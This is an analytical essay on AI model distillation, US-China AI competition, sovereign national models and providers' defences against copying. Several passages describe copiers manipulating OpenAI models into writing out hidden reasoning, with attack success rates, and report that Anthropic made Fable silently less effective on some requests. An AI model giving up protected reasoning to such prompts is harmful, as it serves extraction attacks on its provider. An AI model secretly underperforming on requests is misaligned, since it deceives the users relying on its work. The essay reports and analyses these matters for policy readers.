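Distillation may also leave a laboratory unprepared for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories worry about such self-improvement, which may need sophisticated infrastructure that a company relying on a rival's answers has never built. This lack of infrastructure is a better argument for Zhang's policy than the claim that a student can't surpass its teacher. But the argument applies only to a laboratory that copies instead of building its own reinforcement learning, and several of the Chinese companies accused of distillation seem to be doing both.

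### Why the same lag can matter more later

A lag in months doesn't tell us how far apart two models are in ability. That also depends on how fast the models are improving:

capability gap = pace of progress × lag

If the copying country stayed six months behind the leader while AI systems took over enough research to triple the pace of progress, the gap would equal 18 months of progress at today's pace. The table converts different lags into time at today's pace.

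| Pace of progress | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year |
| 3 times today's | 9 months | 18 months | 3 years |
| 10 times today's | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 25 times today's | 6.25 years | 12.5 years | 25 years |

The last row uses a figure from the AI Futures Project, which modelled a thousandfold increase in research talent, with every AI researcher as good as the best human ones. In the model, progress sped up only 25-fold, because the researchers had to wait for compute to test their ideas.

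Bostrom described a similar case in 2014, in which an AI project takes a year to go from human-level ability to strong superintelligence, far beyond any human. It takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point after which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and three months for the rest. A second project follows the same path six months behind. The leader reaches superintelligence at month 12, while the follower reaches the crossover only at month 15. The lag is still six months, but the two systems now differ greatly in ability.

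Both calculations assume that the lag stays the same when progress speeds up, which is uncertain. If the lag comes from a fixed advantage in compute, it should shrink. Under the simple formula used earlier to estimate the effect of copying, tripling the pace on both sides cuts a six-month lag to two months. Two months at the faster pace brings as much progress as six months does today, so the follower falls no further behind.

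The gap would widen if the delay came from things that don't speed up with research, such as building data centres, or if the leader got AI researchers first. The leader could also keep its best model for its own use. Followers can't distil a model that outsiders can't query, and if progress were three times as fast as today, a two-month delay before release would equal six months of progress at today's pace. Epoch AI thinks the leaders' use of AI in research could widen the gap in capabilities within a few years, even if the gap in compute stays fixed. In April 2026 it judged that the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet large enough to transform the competition.

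### Could a lead become decisive?

A decisive lead is an advantage large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals before they catch up. Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a higher standard, which Katja Grace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 7* as enough of an advantage for complete world domination.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons is the usual test case. Bostrom thinks that from 1945 to 1949, and for some time after, the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened to destroy any Soviet nuclear programme, as the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell urged, or it could have used its position to bargain for a world government with a monopoly on the bomb.

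The United States proposed international control of nuclear technology, and the Soviet Union refused. It is doubtful that American threats would have worked, because the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany. The Soviet Union built its own bomb despite the four-year American lead.

The AI Futures Project thinks a much shorter lead in AI could matter more. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028 and never fully catches up, even though it steals algorithms and finished weights. The group argues that if AI takes over AI research in those years, small differences in how strictly Washington enforces its chip controls could decide whether America or China dominates the future. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares the military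 advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons.

Anthropic describes a more gradual process in its two scenarios for 2028. It expects America's advantage in compute to compound, because better models will increasingly help to build their successors. In the first scenario, stricter American policies have produced the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, and the lead is still growing. China doesn't get the abilities that American models gain in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. But Anthropic doesn't describe either side winning for good, and says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

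AI may also spread as other technologies have. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in Grace's discussion that a small group with a better technology usually sells it or loses its lead to the much larger world outside. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, and he thought such a jump unlikely. Budgets have since grown, and by the same arithmetic a company spending $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold jump, still enormous but easier to imagine. His argument is also weaker for a country than for a company, because the United States already produces about a quarter of the world's output.

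In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued that a lead could be decisive even without a sudden jump. He imagined a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and gave at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He later added a note saying that he had made a big mistake in the original argument. A rival 12 years behind in AI research is not necessarily 12 years behind in everything else.

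A better model has to be used to produce better weapons, factories or medicines before it changes the balance between countries. Anthropic expects some military uses to take weeks, which is plausible for software such as hacking tools. New aircraft and missiles would take longer because they have to be manufactured.

Nuclear weapons may limit the effect even then. Rodriguez, presenting an interview with two sceptics, explains that a country can't test a disarming first strike on the real target, so it can hardly ever be confident of success. Against an arsenal of 600 warheads, roughly the size of China's, a strike that was 95% effective would leave 30, and the attacker would have to accept losing many of its largest cities. A lead in AI could still bring great economic and diplomatic power, even if it didn't make that risk acceptable.

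A country could overtake the leader in what it gets from AI without ever having the best model, if it adopts AI faster. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes this as China's bet. In Anthropic's second scenario, American models are still a few months ahead in 2028, but China puts its own models to use faster in its economy and armed forces, and the balance of power shifts towards it.

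China could also overtake at the frontier by pooling its chips in one project, whether or not it keeps copying. The AI Futures Project assumed that China would start doing this in 2026 and eventually give the project 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American company. If each doubling of compute adds 3.25 months of lead, China would be only two or three months behind. In late 2026, China's chips are still spread among competing companies, and pooling them would leave fewer to serve customers.

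The AI Futures Project thinks China will be in a strong position if AI doesn't take over AI research until the 2030s. It expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American controls remain weak, or in the late 2030s if they become strict.

An early lead can also grow without any sudden jump in capability. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Wider use produces data that improve the models, and the profits pay for more hardware. These feedbacks widen the gap between the economies, while imitation narrows it. For example, if the feedbacks add 20% to the gap each year and imitation removes 30%, the gap closes, but it keeps growing if the two rates are reversed.

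Sytsma ran the model thousands of times under widely varying assumptions, and both outcomes occurred in many runs. The results suggest that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. Once AI is rapidly improving itself, the follower can do little to stop the leader pulling away, but it can still delay or prevent a lead that grows through wider use and reinvestment. These results aren't forecasts, since the model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and never escapes control.

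## Why do governments pay for domestic versions of foreign models?

A government with no frontier developer of its own can rent a foreign model, adapt an open-weight one, copy one, or pay a domestic team to build one from scratch. These options differ most in what happens if the foreign supplier stops providing models.

| Option | Cost | Delay | Control | Exposure to a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
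| Rent | Fees for use; no development cost | None | The provider sets the terms, sees the requests and can change the model | Immediate and complete |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Some post-training, and chips to run the result | The open model's own lag, plus weeks or months | The user can retrain it and run it privately, within the licence, but inherits its flaws | The weights stay; later versions may not come |
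| Copy | A base model, chips, researchers and the rival's answers | Several months for a strong team, longer for others | Full control of the weights, though the copying may breach the provider's terms | The copy stays; the supply of new answers may stop |
| Build from scratch | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system, and more for its successor | A year or more for a new team | Full control of weights, data and method | No model supplier to lose, but the chips are usually foreign |

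In practice the options overlap. DeepSeek paid for its own pre-training and allegedly also learned from American models, and most national programmes reuse published designs. All four options need chips, which nearly every country outside China buys from American companies. A country could therefore keep using its own model after a dispute with the United States but be unable to train the next one.

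### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

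The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards and use the model for hacking. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The order was a letter to one company and was not based on a public rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls the legal reasoning novel because the Commerce Department treated giving someone access to a model as an export.

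On 26 June the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable was back the next day. At the same time, perhaps in return, Anthropic promised to give the government its future frontier models to test before release.

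Allied governments reacted with alarm. The European Commission called the episode further proof that Europe needed its own technology. The episode was especially awkward for officials in Brussels, who were preparing to join an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and minerals (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Britain spent the weekend asking for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (cited in Stan 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*).

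At the G7 summit the following week, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American frontier models. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports President Macron's argument that broader access was in Washington's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be cut off at any moment. The scheme would have made access more predictable, but Washington would presumably still have decided whom to trust.

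The damage was small because Anthropic's older models kept working, as did its American competitors' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Europe had nothing as good as those, so a European model would have made little difference during the 18 days. The allies were worried because it had happened so easily. An order covering every American model would be a much bigger step, but after June it was harder to call that unthinkable.

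### China's policy

Chinese companies could not legally buy Claude, so Beijing had decided against depending on foreign models long before June. The clearest recent statement of that policy is the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which the industry ministry (MIIT) issued with seven other agencies. Its targets for 2027 are a "secure and reliable supply" of key AI technologies, three to five general-purpose models in wide use in manufacturing, and 1,000 industrial AI agents.

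The document supports distillation, but only in passing. It advises manufacturers to train, fine-tune, quantize (store the weights less precisely to save memory) and distill models in the cloud, then run small models on factory equipment. This is distillation in the old sense of shrinking a large model, and the document doesn't mention foreign teacher models.

Open release gets much more attention. MIIT wants a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem by 2027, with Chinese-designed licences and campus tours to promote open source. President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing when he opened the World AI Conference in 2026. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that publishing weights has cost Chinese companies revenue but won them users, trust and recognition abroad. That is a sensible trade given their shortage of chips.

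The policy became more complicated on 16 October 2026, when the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would require a licence to export the weights and private technical details of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations. By 20 October no Chinese model was known to have reached this, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
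- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. The draft doesn't say whose ranking counts.

China's planned export curbs exempt technology that is already public. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* adds that exports involving open-source AI would get streamlined treatment, such as automatic licences. Kimi K3 is exempt despite its size, because Moonshot published it in July. The treatment of its successors is less certain, since the government could presumably stop issuing even automatic licences. ChinaTalk points out that companies now have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Until then, they must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

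The draft does not restrict access through websites and programming interfaces, so it would make Chinese models easier to use as a hosted service than to download and run independently. A government that planned to adapt Chinese open-weight models wants the opposite. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty over future releases for Indian businesses that rely on DeepSeek and Alibaba.

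### South Korea and the meaning of "from scratch"

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national models, in a programme worth about 530 billion won ($390 million). Naver, SK Telecom, LG, Upstage and NC AI led the teams. The government offered them chips, data and help with hiring, and planned to review them every six months until two remained in 2027.

The Korean target is 95% of the performance of the world's leading recent models. Tying the target to recent models is a good idea because it stops a team from succeeding by matching outdated ones. But reaching 95% can be easy or nearly impossible, depending on the test. On an easy test where the leader scores 98%, a model needs only about 93%. On the harder Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, has only 72% of Claude Fable 5.2's points, so it would miss the target.

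The programme's first big argument was about originality. In early January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, another Korean start-up, accused Upstage of deriving its 100-billion-parameter model from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. He had compared the two models' normalisation weights, which rescale the signals inside each layer, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 would mean the two sets of weights were exactly proportional. Upstage showed its training records at a public session the next day, and the accuser later apologised.

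The arithmetic explains why such a high number proves so little. If two unrelated lists both have mean μ and standard deviation σ, their cosine similarity is roughly:

similarity ≈ μ² / (μ² + σ²)

Normalisation weights usually start at exactly 1. If training leaves them with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, two unrelated models will still have a similarity of 1 / 1.01, or about 0.99. The same score for weights that start as random numbers around zero would be strong evidence of copying.

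Naver's case was clearer because its model processed images with a component whose weights came from Alibaba's Qwen, as Naver admitted. The ministry let teams use published designs, but they had to start with fresh weights and do the training themselves. On 15 January it dropped Naver from the programme for lack of originality, and NC AI for its low score. LG scored highest and advanced along with SK Telecom and Upstage.

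The rule makes little sense as protection against a cut-off. Alibaba can't take back a component that Naver has already downloaded, whereas American export controls could interrupt the supply of Nvidia chips to every team. Starting with fresh weights also doesn't make a model independent of its rivals, because a team can train those weights on text generated by a rival's model. The rule is easier to defend if its purpose is to teach Korean engineers how to train large models, since a team that borrows a finished component doesn't learn to make it.

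### India and Britain

India has paid both to adapt foreign models and to build its own. In 2024 its government approved a five-year AI programme with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion), nearly half of it for computing. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, to build a national language model, and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months. A month later Sarvam released a model adapted from one of Mistral's. Sarvam's model drew few downloads at first and much mockery.

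In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters. The company said the larger one beat the original DeepSeek-R1 on most tests with about a sixth of the parameters. That is a respectable result for a small team, but R1 was by then a year old and free to download. India has a better reason than most countries to accept being a year behind, because foreign developers have paid little attention to most of its 22 officially recognised languages.

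Britain has mostly chosen to pay for access to foreign models and to make itself useful to the companies that provide them. Its Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to back British companies and research. That is more than the Korean programme has, but it does not pay for a national frontier model. The government has signed cooperation agreements with the leading American developers, and its AI Security Institute tests their models before release.

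That institute was among the organisations that spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic. Britain then lost access to the model along with everyone else, despite its expertise. But it had the best available models before 12 June and after 30 June, which no domestic programme of that size could have given it.

### The Soviet copy of IBM's System/360

The Soviet Union faced a similar choice over computers in the 1960s. Its engineers had produced good original machines, such as the BESM-6, but the different families couldn't run each other's programs, and there were too few programs for any of them. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a range of compatible machines, large and small, that soon had an enormous library of software.

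At the end of 1967 the Soviet government decided to build its own range of compatible computers. After two years of argument, in which some engineers favoured working with the British company ICL, it chose to copy IBM's System/360. Soviet engineers could not reproduce IBM's components, so they designed their own circuits to execute the same instructions. Several of the Soviet Union's allies shared the work.

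The first Soviet copies of IBM's System/360 went into production around 1972, seven years after IBM's first deliveries. By then IBM was selling its successor, the System/370. Soviet versions of the System/370 appeared from 1977, about six years after the originals. After a decade of copying, the Soviet Union had many more usable computers but had hardly narrowed IBM's lead.

Historians and participants disagree about whether the decision to copy was a mistake. Boris Malinovsky, a Ukrainian computer engineer who became the best-known Soviet historian of computing, thought it ruined a capable school of original design. Sergei Lebedev, who designed the BESM-6, had opposed it at the time. Viktor Przhiyalkovsky, who led the copying project for many years, defended it. The project produced more than 15,000 compatible machines and gave their users software that Soviet programmers could not have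 written in the time available.

The disagreement is about what the original designers would have achieved with the same money. They kept some funding, and Lebedev's institute later built the Elbrus computers for the armed forces. Those were inventive but also late, partly because Soviet factories struggled to make good components. This suggests that copying was not the main cause of the lag, though it may have made the lag worse.

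The warning applies only partly to AI models. A program written for the System/360 needed a compatible machine, so the Soviet Union had made itself dependent on IBM's later designs. Language models take ordinary text, so a company can usually switch models with some retesting. The chips are a closer parallel, because so much AI software is written for Nvidia's. The other danger, that a government assigns its best engineers to reproduce what somebody else has already finished, is as real now as it was in 1967.

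### Is a late and expensive model worth having?

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't build a competitor to Mythos or Fable. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, he argues that it should instead secure access to American models through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen says that Mistral has "fallen far behind" in two years, and that Europe lacks the large data centres and the electricity to do better.

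South Korea's whole programme costs about as much as developing one leading system, and five teams initially shared the money. In June, Mistral was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of around $23 billion, which Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* puts at roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's.

Free models can overtake a national model while it is being built. Suppose a government sets out to match today's frontier and needs 18 months to choose a team, find the chips and train the model. If open-weight models stay about six months behind the frontier, an equally good one will have been free to download for a year by the time the national model arrives.

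A government could justify a national model as insurance against losing access to foreign ones, but it would then have to compare the model with cheaper forms of insurance. For example, a country might have a $2 trillion economy to which AI adds 0.5%, or $10 billion a year, and spend $400 million a year on a national model. If foreign suppliers cut the country off for a year and the national model preserved 70% of the benefit, it would save $7 billion. The model would then pay for itself if the yearly chance of such a cut-off were above about 6%.

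But if an open-weight model already on the country's own machines would preserve 60%, the national model adds only $1 billion, and the chance would have to be 40%. The figures are invented, and the second result depends heavily on how good the open alternative is. Still, the example shows that a national model's main competitor is a free one, and that the case for building gets much stronger if developers stop releasing free models.

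Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns that nobody should count on companies to keep publishing their weights, and he wants Europe to have several developers of its own. China's draft controls and Moonshot's stricter licence make his worry look more reasonable than it did a year ago. DeepSeek's poor results in American security tests are another reason not to rely on Chinese weights.

People who favour domestic models can also accept that the first one will be out of date, because they hope to keep the team that made it. Engineers who have trained a large model can adapt an open one, judge what a foreign supplier is offering, and build another if the supply stops. Baker's group, already the runner-up to AlphaFold 2, followed it quickly, which supports this argument.

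This argument doesn't require a frontier model, however. A team can learn much from smaller training runs at a fraction of the price, which makes India's 105-billion-parameter model easier to justify than an attempt to match Fable. A country can also lose the skills if people leave for American salaries or foreigners buy its companies. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company that had moved to Singapore. Chinese regulators had the deal reversed, which is further than most other governments would go to keep a start-up. ChinaTalk reads the October draft as turning that intervention into a standing rule.

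The evidence on bargaining power is weaker. A buyer with a tolerable alternative can refuse bad terms even if it never uses the alternative, but a downloaded open-weight model provides some of that leverage for free. Other assets may give a government more leverage. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the advanced memory that AI chips need, and the US government would have to consider that before cutting Korea off. The allies protested loudly in June, but the order ended after two weeks of work between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, and Bove does not credit the allies with ending it.

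## What can the leading country do about copying, and what does it cost?

American companies run the models and see most of the requests, so they can act against copying faster than their government. Their defences seemed to have large effects within months. The government has mostly responded to distillation with warnings and debates over bills, but it has gone much further on chips.

### Hiding the reasoning

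A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so somebody has to store that reasoning even when the provider hides it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and passes it to the customer's software, which holds it in a form the customer can't read and returns it with the next request.

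In July 2026 copiers tried to make OpenAI's models write this reasoning out. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, they manipulated the models rather than breaking the encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI counted 16,000 attempts from over 4,000 users, mostly on two days, and stopped the campaign by 28 July. It believes people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign. Independent researchers found similar weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could no longer exploit them once the companies had responded.

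Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that distillers now harvest around 90% to 99% less data. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* lists the main changes. New API accounts can no longer alter some earlier parts of a conversation with Anthropic's latest models, and older, less protected models can't access the newer ones' reasoning. Anthropic also trained two classifiers, programs that sort requests, to detect extraction attempts.

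After a 99% cut, a copier making the 1.6 million exchanges a day attributed to Alibaba would still get 16,000, enough to collect in 50 days as many examples as DeepSeek used to distil R1. After a 90% cut, it would take five days. A developer training a frontier model now probably wants much more data, so the loss would still hurt. Anthropic also measures only its own service, and KultureGeek points out that copiers may have gone to other providers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

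OpenAI instead measured how often attacks that it launched on its own models succeeded. *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with its new safeguards. An attacker who used to need about two attempts per success would now need 500. Attempts to recover the reasoning behind the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9% success, or about 111 attempts per success, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). A copier would choose the easier target, so the number of attempts needed per success has risen about 60-fold, from two to 111. The attackers in these tests were AI models, and determined people might do better.

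OpenAI also tested how much a copier gains from seeing a model's hidden reasoning. It trained two versions of the same student model on a teacher's programming and defensive security work. One version saw the exact reasoning, while the other saw only what customers normally see, including summaries. After the first round of training, the version with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it did better only when it could use the most compute OpenAI tried, and did worse with less. OpenAI still thinks protecting the reasoning can limit the spread of hacking skills. That may be true, but the experiment also suggests that a student can learn a lot from what a provider doesn't hide.

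### Why code and actions are harder to hide

A customer who asks a model to repair a program has to receive the repaired program. If the model works as an agent, it also searches files, runs commands, reads the error messages and tries again, often on the customer's machine. The provider can hide the model's reasoning between these steps, but the customer's software has to receive each command to carry it out.

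A record of such a session makes good training data because it shows what the model did in each situation and what happened next. The copier can also run the program's tests to filter out failures. Anthropic says MiniMax targeted this kind of work. OpenAI counts tool use among the things that customers normally see.

Some researchers have tried to alter a model's answers so that they remain useful to readers but make poor training data. In published tests, rewording the answers has mostly done little to stop even simple attempts at copying. Removing the reasoning has worked better, but only for tasks that depend on it. Altering code is riskier, because a small change that makes it less useful for training another model may also break it for the customer.

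When Anthropic secretly weakened some of its model's answers, even customers whose answers were not weakened could no longer be sure that a bad answer was unintentional. When it released Fable 5 in June, it passed suspected distillation requests to an older model and told the user, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. But for some requests for help in developing frontier AI, it made Fable less effective without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had changed course by 11 June after a backlash, though it continued to downgrade some requests.

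### Blocking accounts

A provider can also try to identify the copier instead of the suspicious request. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, divides the clues into four kinds: what a customer asks, who the customer appears to be, where the request comes from and how the account behaves over time. Resellers can disguise most of these, but not the request itself, because the model has to read it.

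Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. Bans alone do little to stop a reseller that treats them as a running cost, and CNAS found one that lists them among its expenses. So since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, which makes repeated attempts expensive.

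Defenses against copying also burden honest customers. Anthropic says its classifier has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but if Claude received a billion legitimate requests a day (an invented figure), the classifier could still wrongly block up to a million of them. Some of the affected customers would pay for an answer they never got. Anthropic also warned developers that they might have to adjust software that shortens the earlier part of a conversation or changes the available tools midway, both of which are common in long tasks.

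The company loses money too. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. It charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, so a trillion tokens at that price would bring in $25 million. Input is usually cheaper, so the real figure is probably lower. Turning away a few trillion tokens would therefore cost Anthropic tens of millions of dollars, which is a small loss if the defences delay a rival that sells much cheaper models.

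### Sharing what the companies know

A copier can split its requests among several providers so none sees the whole campaign. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation. OpenAI later gave its findings on the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and to the government.

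The law slows information sharing between AI companies. Competitors that exchange information risk breaking antitrust law, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider can disclose about its customers. CNAS wants official guidance that would permit companies to share technical clues such as hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies could compare hashes to discover that they had received the same prompt without showing it to each other. But an ordinary hash changes completely if a single word changes, so to match reworded prompts they would need a type that gives similar codes for similar texts.

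Cloud companies leave a bigger gap in detection. A business can use Claude through Amazon, which guarantees that it won't share customers' requests or the model's answers with the model's developer, so Anthropic may be unable to look for distillation there. Amazon could look instead, but it has less reason to because it earns money from many developers' models, including Chinese ones. Giving Anthropic access to the requests would remove the privacy that many businesses pay for.

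### Why the law fits badly

If a copier gets past these defences, the provider has no obvious legal remedy. Toner (2026) describes the American companies' complaint as one about breach of their terms of service, a contract that binds only those who agreed to it. A developer that buys finished conversations from a reseller may never have accepted Anthropic's terms, and the reseller may have dissolved by the time Anthropic finds it. Even if Anthropic won in an American court, it would have trouble collecting damages in China.

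Copyright is poorly suited to stopping this copying because it protects human authors. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that a work created by AI alone cannot be copyrighted. The main providers' terms also generally give customers any rights that exist in the answers. A company that sued a rival for training on its text would also weaken its own defence against authors who sue it for training on theirs.

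Trade-secret law protects only secrets, so it is hard to apply to a model's ordinary answers, which the provider sells to almost anyone. American trade-secret law also expressly permits reverse engineering. The law fits a model's hidden reasoning better, because the provider conceals it and a copier has to use deceptive prompts to extract it. *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) might help providers protect ordinary answers too. In that case, a federal appeals court held that using a program to collect a huge number of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. No court has settled whether that ruling covers 151 million exchanges with a chatbot.

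The laws against fraud and hacking are more promising. CNAS thinks using false credentials may amount to wire fraud and unauthorised access to a computer. But these laws punish how a copier gained access, so they wouldn't help against a company that opened an account in its own name and paid its bills. They are also hard to enforce abroad. In 2024 Microsoft sued a network that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, and the named defendants lived in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain.

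### The memorandum, the bills and the blacklist

The White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 was the first major American response to distillation. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026), the government promised to encourage information sharing, help companies detect copying, and work with them on ways to hold copiers accountable. The memorandum announced no penalties. A second memorandum, in June, told the defence secretary and the NSA director to help companies protect their models from theft and copying, according to Government Executive (2026).

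By mid-November, Congress had considered penalties but had not enacted any. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to assess copying campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). A House committee approved it unanimously on 22 April. On 15 November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January.

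The government could act sooner by putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, which would require a licence to export American technology to them. By mid-October it had not blacklisted any Chinese laboratory over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). CNAS pointed out on 2 June that a listing might not stop an American company from giving a listed company access to its models, because the department did not consider model access subject to its controls. Ten days later the department treated access to Fable as an export when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners. If that reasoning is sound, a listing could restrict more than CNAS assumed, but the department withdrew the order before any court had ruled on it.

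CNAS therefore recommends that the president use emergency economic powers, first to bar American companies from serving the accused laboratories and to impose full financial sanctions on the resellers. If the copying continued, the president would then impose full sanctions on the laboratories.

Since Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China, a ban on serving these laboratories would add little. Full sanctions would do more damage, especially to MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue abroad. They would also affect American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all offer Chinese open-weight models. A large hosting company needs an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3, and sanctions would presumably make such agreements illegal.

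### The rule on renting chips abroad

American rules already kept the most advanced chips out of China, but a Chinese company could rent them from a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand. On 15 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to prevent this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who supplies such chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. Suppliers must check who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. The rule also covers chips already installed if the data centre starts using them for such a customer.

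The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek trained V3 in about 55 days on 2,048 chips that calculate at about the same speed. It would have needed about 150 days with 750 chips, and V3 is two years old. A company could apparently still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected data centres. It could use them for experiments or to generate training text, but a large training run needs closely linked chips.

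Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the full effect may not appear until February 2027. The rule also covers customers that train or provide models on behalf of Chinese companies, which closes an obvious loophole (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls. The bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to give it this power. In an unusual step, the bureau's announcement attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which the law firm sees as a sign of disagreement within the government.

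Export controls on chips also burden other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and meets reporting requirements. This puts local data-centre companies at a disadvantage against American competitors operating there, and they may eventually look for chips elsewhere.

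### Shenzhen and the threat of retaliation

President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, with little detail. It did not mention chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Neither side was reported to have won a concession on distillation.

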